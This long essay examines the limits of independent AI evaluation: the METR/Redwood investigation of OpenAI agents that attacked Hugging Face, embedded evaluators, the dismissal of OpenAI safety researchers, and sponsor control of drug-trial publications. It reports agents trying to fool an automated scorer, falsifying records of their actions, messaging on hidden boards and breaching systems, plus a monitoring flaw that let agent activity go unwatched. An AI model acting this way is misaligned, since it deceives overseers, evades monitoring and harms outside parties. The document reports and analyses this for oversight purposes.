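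OpenAI also limited the public version of the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The private version contained more than 100. The investigators picked the thirty they considered most important and paraphrased others, using special brackets to mark each paraphrase and any part they were unsure about. They left out at least one excerpt because they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it responsibly.

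Limiting the number of excerpts is a strange way to protect secrets, since it does not identify any passage as secret. OpenAI may have reasoned that competitors learn more about a model from a hundred examples of its thinking than from thirty. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day as the investigators' report, includes at least a dozen raw excerpts that the company chose itself. One advantage of the limit is that the investigators decided which excerpts to keep, whereas a company that strikes out individual passages can remove the most embarrassing ones first.

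The investigators also reported making "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response to OpenAI's comments. Factual reviews normally lead to corrections, and edits for clarity are unobjectionable. Edits to emphasis and tone are more open to objection because they affect how an evaluator interprets its findings.

Suppose a draft opens with "Agents falsified the records of their own actions" and explains on the next page that the examples were small. After comments from the developer, it opens with "Agents ran small tests of ways to alter their records". Both versions are accurate and neither reveals a secret, but many readers would find only the first alarming.

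The drafts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI's comments changed the presentation, or in which direction. The published report lists the falsified records among its main findings at the front, so the comments did not hide that result. However, METR could not say that the company's review left its tone unchanged, which it had been able to say in its notes on OpenAI's models.

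### The redaction statement and the footnote on access

The report has a redaction statement above the text, like the one in METR's Frontier Risk Report. According to the statement, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions" apart from anything "explicitly noted in this report".

As in that report, the statement allows for exceptions noted in the text. It does not cover evidence that the investigators never received or sentences that they reworded themselves. "Our conclusions" refers to conclusions about the seven agreed questions, so a fact could be essential to understanding why OpenAI's staff failed to stop the agents and still be unimportant to those conclusions.

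Wijk and colleagues say that, within those limits, readers can learn from the statement whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe.

A hurried reader could still take the statement to mean that nothing important is missing from the story. The version on Redwood's website makes this mistake less likely because Wijk and colleagues print the dates in scope directly above the statement.

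In a footnote, METR described an influence that the statement does not cover. METR said it relies on good working relationships with companies and does not want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. It acknowledged that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but the investigators stood by their substantive claims and conclusions.

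METR had made a similar admission about its report on four developers. It is concerned about its own access, but also that if the first company to invite investigators gets a humiliating report, the next may invite nobody. Either concern has the same effect on the text, and readers cannot tell which passages it changed.

Better contract terms would not remove this influence. Even if OpenAI had given up any right to read the report in advance, METR would still have wanted to be invited to the next investigation. The influence would weaken only if someone other than the developer chose the investigators.

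### What OpenAI reported about itself

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's report was shorter than the investigators', at 37 pages compared with 91, but covered a longer period and many more subjects. Its account began in May, when agents in training first left messages for one another, and continued through the attack on OpenAI's systems on 19 July to the company's response and its plans to prevent this from happening again. OpenAI's summary also discussed how training might have encouraged the behaviour.

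METR and Redwood examined the agents' conduct, while OpenAI examined its own. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its contents was outside their scope. Outside advisers helped OpenAI, including the security firm CrowdStrike, which it engaged to validate key findings. But these advisers worked for the company, as part of a response that also involved its lawyers.

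OpenAI did disclose some embarrassing facts. In late May, one of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test and advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI resumed such tests on 7 July after an outage, and the attack on Hugging Face began within days.

Readers have only OpenAI's thin account of why its staff responded as they did. A critical blog post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, calls these missed warnings the company's worst failure and says the report hardly explains the decisions behind them. It also compares two sentences by OpenAI about the early signals. In the summary, as the post quotes it, they "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the full report they "could have". The second wording notes a possibility without admitting a fault, as the first does, and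 no outsider had a say in which one OpenAI used.

The outside investigation added a good deal to OpenAI's account of the agents' behaviour, which both reports cover. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain solutions to their test. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. By late August, OpenAI was also stressing the agents' attempts to satisfy the scorer. The company said the investigators' work had informed its analysis, though its own inquiry was still going on and might have reached the same view. Forlini also pointed out that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions it gave the agents. The investigators did describe them. Each agent was told to use one specified weakness in its target and was told that any other approach would fail.

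### Limits on scope and limits on wording

OpenAI's influence took several forms, and the redaction statement covers only some of them.

| Limit | What readers lose | Covered by the redaction statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Period ending on 13 July | Independent findings about the later attack on OpenAI's systems | No |
| Seven agreed questions | Independent findings about OpenAI's conduct and the causes in training | No |
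| No use of the main model | Tests of how it would behave in other circumstances | No |
| Redaction of non-public information | Particular facts, figures and reasons | Yes |
| Thirty raw excerpts | The exact words of much of the agents' reasoning | Yes, as a limit noted in the text |
| Comments on emphasis and tone | The investigators' original presentation | No |

The agreement did not let the investigators make findings about the warnings OpenAI missed, so OpenAI had no such findings to remove. Evaluators can judge whether a redacted sentence mattered because they know what it said, but when a developer narrows the scope of an evaluation, they never learn what they would have found.

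The exclusions also weakened the investigators' answers to questions within the scope. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained enough access to OpenAI's systems to alter or delete messages relatively easily. The investigators thought such tampering was unlikely but could not check, because the transcripts from those days were excluded. They also found that no agent had managed to rewrite its earlier records by 13 July, but could not rule out that one succeeded later that week.

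An evaluator can easily tell readers about limits on an investigation's scope. If a report says the investigation ended on 13 July, readers know that its findings don't cover anything later. Changes of emphasis are harder to disclose, because the evaluator would have to publish its draft to show them.

In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site for weeks. Wijk and colleagues had recorded that agents communicated in other places, and OpenAI's researchers told them that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. But the agreement left out the question of whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, and people with no special access found part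 of the answer on the open internet within two weeks.

### The critics and the investigators

Blumenthal's letter also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI dictated the terms of the audit, allowed data on only one week and limited other access. This is largely right, although the formal period was longer than a week and OpenAI gave the investigators much more data and time than it had first planned.

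Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had refused any of the investigators' requests. Their report contains part of the answer. OpenAI never supplied all the data the investigators proposed on 3 August. It also said it could not feasibly reconstruct the exact times of the agents' actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.

Blumenthal also warned, citing a post by Redwood Research head Buck Shlegeris, that technical changes in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, could make it harder to detect abuse and to carry out investigations like this one. The team had learned why the agents acted as they did mostly by reading reasoning that the models wrote out in words. Greenblatt likewise expects that future models may do this reasoning internally, without words. Outsiders would then learn much less from the transcripts, even if a developer handed over every one without restriction.

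Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI to release its logs. OpenAI did not release them, and its reply pointed to several publications, including the METR and Redwood report. Casar called the reply insufficient. The investigators' terms did not prevent OpenAI from using their work this way, and a company can easily present a narrow independent report as an answer to broad questions. OpenAI publicly described the work as an "independent investigation" of alignment issues in the incident, which is accurate about who did the work but leaves out who set its limits.

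Some readers online objected to the word "independent". They argued that nobody in another industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it, comment on its tone and decide whether to invite the authors back. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a plane crash. AEF-1, the standard that METR helped write, supports them on one point, because it calls for evaluators to control their own scope.

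The investigators never claimed to have that much freedom, and they set out the limits near the start of the report. They thanked OpenAI for answering questions and sharing data during a busy period, and called the exercise an excellent precedent. As Platformer noted, OpenAI let them in voluntarily. The alternative that summer was probably no outside investigation. That is a good reason to value the report, but the company under investigation chose the dates, so calling the precedent "excellent" is generous.

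OpenAI's control over confidential facts did not extend to the investigators' opinions about published ones. Days after publication, Cotra wrote in a personal essay that, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The joint report contains no judgement as stark. The difference may come from OpenAI's comments, METR's caution or disagreement among the three authors, though a personal essay is also a more natural place for such a judgement.

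Other readers thought the team should have withdrawn publicly when it could not examine how the agents first began to cooperate. The investigators had some leverage, because OpenAI had already announced their involvement and would have had to explain their departure. But if they had withdrawn, the public would have lost the findings about the agents' motives and the falsified records, which the team could make within its existing scope. Withdrawal would have been the better choice if OpenAI had refused to let the team disclose the limits of its work, or had held it to the original two days and 80 transcripts and still called the result independent.

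## Evaluators inside the company and the dismissals at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised longer arrangements, in which outside evaluators would work inside the company with much the same access as its own staff. Such evaluators learn a great deal by talking to employees, so their findings depend partly on what employees feel free to tell them. Within a month, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation.

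### The promises of September 2026

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* traces this kind of assessment to METR's three-week test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. METR found that changing a single setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from outside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so that the monitoring skipped it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that the monitoring missed helper agents started by other agents, a bug Anthropic fixed in less than a day.

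On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The team would verify that Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei admitted that however long Anthropic's own reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes this line to support the view that a long report is not necessarily complete.

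Amodei also proposed that the company could redact only material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, and not findings that were merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" is a wide category at a company whose main asset is its research methods.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He promised access but did not specify whom the evaluators could talk to, who would keep their notes or what they could publish.

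### Anthropic's terms with METR

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions and limits on access.

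Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

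These terms are much better for METR than those of its October review, which Anthropic could have blocked. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research, but that report doesn't show how these terms work in practice. In the post that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said work on the report had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

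The exception for architecture could still matter a good deal, because a new architecture could let a model reason without words and leave evaluators less to read. An evaluator who asks why a new model has become harder to monitor may need the architectural details that staff must withhold. Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share these details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

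Clubic also reports that Anthropic's agreements separate the six from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that colleagues who don't work at the developer periodically review the findings, in case the embedded team has grown too close to the developer. The separation protects secrets, but colleagues can't review the findings properly if they can't see the evidence.

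Only METR has these terms. Anthropic has three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at that level, even though its own rules do not allow developers to conceal unfavourable findings. It is currently reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. That gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, although no money is involved.

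The press accounts of Anthropic's announcement describe rules for staff contact and publication, but none mentions who may keep, copy or read the evaluators' notes.

### Proposed terms for access, records and independence

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has the fullest set of proposals on these matters. As a baseline, it proposes giving evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers. It also says the developer should grant requests for further information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators.

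In return, the developer may take precautions against leaks. It could issue its own laptops, vet the evaluators, escort them in sensitive areas, log what they open, and restrict what they take away. It could also have lawyers review their notes or place the notes in escrow, where a third party holds them under agreed rules. Other industries take similar precautions. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems but not change them.

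To keep evaluators independent, the paper proposes disclosing conflicts of interest, replacing evaluators between reviews, and making them wait before they join the developer or a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before they accept paid work from a bank they supervised. Such rules are harder to apply in AI, where few people have the necessary skills and each replacement must learn the company's systems from scratch. The paper therefore relies mainly on disclosure. It also recommends that the developer promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

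Several of these precautions can also weaken an evaluation. The paper warns that too much developer control over access, notes or records could undermine the evaluation's independence.

### How a developer can shape findings before a draft exists

Suppose that 10 of the 40 engineers who run a company's monitoring system know that a filter discards serious alerts before anyone reads them. Evaluators interview five engineers. If they choose the five at random and everyone is candid, they have about a 78% chance of hearing about the filter. If fear keeps each of the 10 silent half the time, the chance drops to about 50%. If the company chooses the five, the chance can be zero even if nobody lies. The company may not have intended to hide anything and may, for example, have sent the managers because they were free that afternoon.

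Suppose one engineer does talk and says, "We tightened the filter in May because the reviewers couldn't keep up." The evaluator writes this down, but a company lawyer checks the notes before they leave the building and removes the sentence because it reveals how the system works. Two weeks later, the evaluator remembers that there was a problem but not the date or the reason, and writes in the draft report, "Some alerts may go unread." The developer has nothing to redact from the draft, so the evaluator can truthfully publish a redaction statement saying that nobody removed anything important from it.

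Access logs can show whether an evaluator copied files outside the scope, which also protects evaluators whom the company wrongly suspects. But a manager who reads the logs during the assessment can also see where the questions are leading and which employees have been helpful. A company could reduce this risk by giving the logs to its security staff and keeping them from the managers under assessment unless there is a specific suspicion. The evaluators could also keep a full set of notes on site that the company cannot alter, and extend their redaction statement to cover anything the company stopped them from taking away.

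Evaluators can't avoid these problems by relying on documents alone. In its pilot review of Anthropic's risk report, METR used written answers and interviews as well as documents. Employees can explain what a dataset leaves out or how a rule works in practice, and suggest questions the evaluator hadn't thought of. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that evaluators' presence may also lead employees to censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see.

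### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment, about a week before they published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies on 8 October 2026. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the attack.

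Their accounts come from posts on X and from the letter. The Indian Express (2026) and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* quote the posts, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes the letter.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way Korbak communicated with METR | Talking to METR was part of the job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
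| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied a leak of intellectual property | Balesni never shared intellectual property and took care to remove sensitive details from materials |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | Wang had once needed the access for work and could not get the IT department to remove it |

Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that developers are losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni called the official reasons a pretext and said OpenAI had punished the three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

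OpenAI denies this. It said an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It told NPR, whose story KJZZ carried, that the three broke its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

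Nobody disputes that the three researchers had been prominent in OpenAI's safety work, or that OpenAI dismissed them and told them it no longer trusted them with information. Both sides also seem to agree that contact with an outside evaluator was part of the case, since OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond such contact and did not say the contact was irrelevant. They disagree about whether the researchers broke a rule and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals.

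The public lacks almost all the evidence that could settle this. The text of the policies would show whether they were as clear as OpenAI says. The messages to METR would show whether Korbak revealed anything METR wasn't entitled to know, and Wang's requests to the IT department would support or undermine the explanation about the inbox. The most useful evidence about motive would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had done similar things without criticising the company. METR received some of the messages but declined to comment. The researchers may not know everything the investigation found, and OpenAI has chosen not to publish the findings.

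Wang said the three were not the first employees to leave OpenAI under suspicious circumstances. In April 2024, the company dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner has since said the leak allegation was a pretext for punishing him for warning the board about security. The earlier case helps explain why many outsiders believed the three researchers in 2026, but it isn't evidence of what any of them did.

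### The letter and OpenAI's response

The researchers made three main recommendations, which thezvi reproduces. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and not use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it, to preserve the ability to monitor its most advanced models, and to continue supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. They also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

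In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. On 9 October, the company said publicly that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, would announce details in the coming weeks, and remained committed to embedding them. The statement did not include the rules on staff contact that the researchers had requested. As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have expressed support for the recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them, so only its later conduct can be much evidence of its intentions.

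Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to withdraw from METR. METR and Redwood published their test of OpenAI's agent monitoring in October, but they may have agreed on that work long before. Apollo Research separately assessed OpenAI in November. OpenAI has therefore not stopped working with outside evaluators, though neither piece of work shows whether METR will get the employee-like access that Altman promised.

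### What would let staff answer candidly

Whatever OpenAI's motive was, its remaining staff know that METR's main contact lost his job and says the company blamed his communication with METR, but they don't know what he allegedly did wrong. Even if the dismissal was justified, a cautious employee will now tell an evaluator less than the rules allow. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing its rule on what staff may tell evaluators, which it can do without discussing the three cases or naming anyone.

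A named contact is a partial solution. Someone who knows the systems and the limits can answer quickly and is less likely to reveal a secret by accident. But Korbak had that role, and it evidently didn't protect him. Relying on a single contact also lets the company control what evaluators hear, and evaluators lose much of their knowledge of the company if that person leaves. Evaluators should therefore be able to approach other employees privately, as METR proposed in October and as Anthropic allowed during its pilot review.

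Written authorisation would probably have helped more. Suppose Korbak had held a one-page document that allowed him to discuss the agents' transcripts and OpenAI's monitoring with METR, but not unreleased products, and named someone to decide doubtful cases within a day. OpenAI could then have pointed to the message that broke the rule, or Korbak could have shown that none did. The permission should cover whole subjects and remain in force, because a manager who must approve each conversation learns who wants to talk and can say no. Anthropic's rule, which lets staff share everything outside a few listed categories, comes close to this. Such permission wouldn't have helped Wang, whose case as she describes it had nothing to do with evaluators.

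Permission to talk to evaluators does little for employees who can be fired for using it. The protections against retaliation in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cover the evaluators but not the employees who answer their questions. A company could promise not to punish good-faith answers on permitted subjects. If it wanted to dismiss someone over contact with an evaluator, it could give its reasons in writing and let a board committee review the decision before the dismissal took effect. The evaluator could tell the committee what the employee had disclosed, which would supply some of the evidence missing from the public dispute at OpenAI.

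Such a promise might protect an employee who gives away valuable secrets and defends this as candour, so a company can reasonably object to it. But an employee who says too much to METR does far less damage than one who says the same thing to a competitor, because the evaluator has already signed a confidentiality agreement. The company can usually ask the evaluator to delete the information and remind the employee of the rule. It can't make the evaluator forget, which is a good reason for waiting periods before evaluators join a competitor. The company should reserve dismissal for employees who deliberately or repeatedly ignore a limit they knew about.

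Even these protections would not make every conversation safe. If only three people know a fact and it appears in the report, their manager can guess who talked. Evaluators can protect a source by confirming the fact with a document or a second witness before using it. They can also state in the report who chose the interviewees and whether anyone from management was in the room.

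## Publication rights in company-funded drug trials

Drug companies and university researchers fought over approval rights long before AI developers hired outside evaluators. The company that funds a trial, called the sponsor, often puts publication terms in the contract or the trial protocol, which is the advance plan for running and analysing the trial. Medicine also has evidence that AI evaluation lacks, because drug regulators hold the results of trials that never appeared in a journal. Researchers can therefore compare what companies found with what doctors could read.

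### Betty Dong's study of Synthroid

In 1987, Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare its thyroid drug, Synthroid, with three competing preparations of the same hormone. Dong had published a letter the year before that preferred two brand-name products, one of them Synthroid, so she must have seemed like a safe choice. Rennie (1997), a deputy editor of the medical journal JAMA, reconstructed the dispute in *Thyroid Storm* and wrote that both sides had expected Synthroid to do better than the other preparations.

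The contract Dong signed in May 1988 made the trial's data confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. University policy forbade such clauses, but until 1993 no general rule required a central office to review these contracts, and Dong assumed the wording was routine. Like the publication clause in OpenAI's excerpts, the clause in Dong's contract listed no grounds on which the company could refuse consent.

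Boots Pharmaceuticals took over Flint and sent representatives to the research site about three times a year. They raised only small problems. At the end of 1990, Dong sent Boots the results, which showed that all four preparations were bioequivalent, meaning roughly that they deliver the same amount of hormone to the blood at the same speed. This was bad news for Boots because Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, helped by the manufacturer's claims that other preparations were not equivalent. Dong's team estimated that patients could save $356 million a year by switching.

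Over the next four years, Boots criticised almost every part of the study, from patient selection to the blood tests. It objected to statistical methods it had agreed to and complained that the team had omitted procedures the protocol did not require. It also alleged breaches of research ethics, but did not respond when UCSF asked for specifics. Two university investigations found only minor, easily corrected problems. In August 1994, UCSF told Boots there was no reason to suppress the paper.

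The researchers had submitted the paper to JAMA that April, after making many changes to accommodate Boots. JAMA sent it to five reviewers, accepted it in November and planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. On 13 January, Dong withdrew it. University lawyers had earlier reassured her that such contracts had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Boots was about to sell its drug business, and the university feared a large claim for damages. The chemical company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion that March and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

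While the contract kept the researchers from publishing, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data in July 1995, in a journal where their lead author was an associate editor. They listed 18 "major study limitations", reached the opposite conclusion from the researchers and did not acknowledge the people who had done the study. Doctors could now read only the sponsor's interpretation of the trial. The clause also made it hard for the researchers to ask for help. When the American Thyroid Association debated whether to write urging Knoll to release the paper, the paper's senior author stayed away, partly because the contract barred him from discussing it. The association, which got more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, narrowly voted against writing.

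The Wall Street Journal made the dispute public on 25 April 1996. Knoll had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it knew of no study, published or unpublished, that compared such drugs over a long period in patients with thyroid disease. On 7 November 1996, the FDA replied that Dong's was such a study, that Knoll had not disclosed the results, and that the company had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid. Less than three weeks later, Knoll agreed to stop blocking the paper. JAMA published it on 16 April 1997, more than six years after Boots had received the results.

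Knoll's president said the company had stopped a flawed study that would have endangered millions of patients. Some of the scientific doubts were reasonable. Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997), in *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*, concluded only that the four preparations were interchangeable for most patients, and Rennie accepted that an important hormone level had differed in individual patients although the averages were similar. Wartofsky (1997), in *Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine Preparations*, criticised the study in another journal. But critics could make all these points after publication, as Knoll did in a letter in the same issue of JAMA, so the company had not needed an approval right to correct the science.

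A later dispute at UCSF went better for the researchers. They had found that an experimental AIDS vaccine did not work, and refused to let its manufacturer, Immune Response, insert its own statistical analyses into their paper. The company withheld some of the data, but the researchers published anyway. In September 2000, Immune Response began a $7 million legal action, which ended only after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed publication. The university could rely on its contract this time, but a right to publish does not guarantee access to all the data, and the researchers had to publish without some of it.

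### Rights to review, delay and forbid

Several teams have counted how often sponsors had such powers. Their results are easy to misread because a "publication constraint" can range from a right to read the draft to a right to block publication.

In a 2006 JAMA study, Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues examined the protocols of 44 company-initiated trials that ethics committees in Copenhagen had approved in 1994–95, the articles that resulted, and another 44 protocols from 2004. In half of the earlier protocols and 61% of the later ones, the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post about the study, reports that another 41% of the earlier protocols and 32% of the later ones contained other constraints, such as a right to review the manuscript. No article from the earlier trials mentioned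 any of these constraints. The combined totals are 91% and 93%, but they include sponsors that could only read and comment.

A Danish drug industry body publicly attacked the study and formally accused its authors of scientific misconduct (Gornall, 2009, *Industry attack on academics*). A different team then found that constraints were also common in Switzerland, Germany and Canada. In *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2016) studied 647 protocols for trials with industry involvement, which six ethics committees in those countries had approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could forbid publication or at least review the manuscript.

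Kasenda and colleagues had planned to count these two rights separately, but merged them because the wording in the protocols was ambiguous. The 86% is therefore not the share of companies with a veto. The ambiguity probably helps the sponsor, since researchers who can't tell whether a company can stop their paper have good reason to act as if it can. Of the 268 published trials whose agreements the team could read, 197 did not mention the agreement in the article. In 18 cases, the article suggested that the authors had been free to publish, although the protocol contained a constraint.

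A smaller study distinguishes more clearly between the rights. In *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021) used freedom of information requests to obtain documents for 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish ethics committees had approved in late 2012 and early 2013. Many sponsors had more than one of these rights.

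| What the documents allowed | Trials (of 42) |
|---|---|
| The sponsor may review publications in advance | 30 |
| The sponsor may comment, but researchers need not follow the comments | 14 |
| The sponsor may comment, and researchers must follow the comments | 13 |
| The sponsor may delay publication | 21 |
| Researchers may not publish for a set period | 22 |

In 14 of the trials, the sponsor's right was close to a factual review. In the 13 where researchers had to follow the sponsor's comments, it was close to a right of approval, because the sponsor could use a comment to have a finding removed. A study that reported only the 30 rights of review would have hidden this difference. None of the consent documents for the 30 trials told patients about the constraints.

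US universities described much stricter contracts. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed the administrators who negotiate them at 107 of the 122 medical schools they approached, and published the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2005. Of these administrators, 93% said they would not let a company keep researchers from publishing negative results, according to California Healthline's *Many Medical Schools Allow Broad Pharmaceutical Industry Involvement in Clinical Research*. But Croasdale (2005) reports in *Drug trial agreements called into question* that many institutions let sponsors influence publication in other ways, and the administrators disagreed much more about these less obvious kinds of control. Half would let the sponsor draft the manuscript, and 24% would let it insert its own statistical analyses, according to PsychiatryOnline's *Varying Standards Characterize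 Industry-Academia Relationship* (2005).

These answers are hard to compare with the European protocols because Mello's team asked administrators what they would accept, while the other teams read what researchers had submitted to ethics committees. Mello and colleagues also warned that companies might take their trials to more permissive institutions, though outsiders could not easily tell which ones those were. Robert Freedman, the incoming editor of the American Journal of Psychiatry, was more worried about commercial firms that run trials for drug companies, because these firms generally have no governing board that can set a policy on contracts.

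### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files and in journals

Contracts show what a sponsor could do. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured how far the published record of antidepressant trials differed from the full record held by the FDA. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application and specify in advance how it will measure success (the primary outcome). It must later report the result on that measure, along with the raw data. It therefore can't drop a disappointing trial from the FDA's files or switch to a measure that looks better.

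Turner and colleagues took 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in all, and looked for the matching journal articles.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgement | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the 11 trials that were published as positive, the drug had not clearly beaten a placebo on the primary outcome. Nine of the articles left that result out. The other two reported it but gave more prominence to a favourable result on another measure. Trials usually measure many outcomes, and one may well look good by chance.

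As in the invented example of blocked and softened AI evaluations, these numbers separate the effect of non-publication from the effect of rewriting. The FDA judged that 49% of the trials were not positive. If non-publication had been the only problem, 14 of the 51 published trials (27%) would have been reported as not positive. Because some were rewritten favourably, only three (6%) were. The average benefit of the drugs looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. The drugs still did better than a placebo on the full evidence, but by less than doctors had reason to believe.

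Turner and colleagues did not examine contracts, and they could not tell whether authors and sponsors had failed to submit papers or journals had rejected them. SPIRIT, an initiative that sets standards for trial protocols, attributes most non-publication to researchers or sponsors who never submit their results. That still doesn't show that anyone used a veto, because a company that runs a trial itself can choose not to write it up, and researchers may lose interest in a drug that failed.

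In the data from Kasenda and colleagues, researchers published 61% of the trials in which the company could review or forbid publication, and 72% of those with no constraint. But only 39 trials had no constraint, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Most of those 39 were also led by researchers rather than companies, and the larger group combines trials where the company could forbid publication with trials where it could only review it. None of these studies isolates the effect of a veto clause. That would require comparing trials that were alike in everything except the contract.

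### Sponsors' reasons and time limits

Mello pointed out that company contracts involve proprietary information, which is not an issue in government research contracts. For example, in many countries inventors can lose the right to patent an invention if they publish it before applying. Kasenda and colleagues mention another good reason for restrictions, which is that one hospital in a multi-hospital trial may confuse doctors about the trial as a whole if it publishes its own patients' results early.

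These reasons justify a delay but not a permanent ban. Kasenda and colleagues would accept a restriction until the main results are out, or a limited delay for a patent application, but they don't consider a general reference to confidentiality sufficient grounds for either. The University of California's policy allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment, plus 60 more if someone needed to file a patent application. If Dong's contract had included these terms, Boots could have delayed a draft for three months at most.

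Many agreements at other institutions gave sponsors more power over publication. Rennie cites a Carnegie Mellon study of university-industry research centres, in which 53% of the agreements let the sponsor delay publication and 35% let it delete information. In the Danish trials of 2012–13, half of the sponsors could still delay publication, though the counts don't include how long a delay was allowed.

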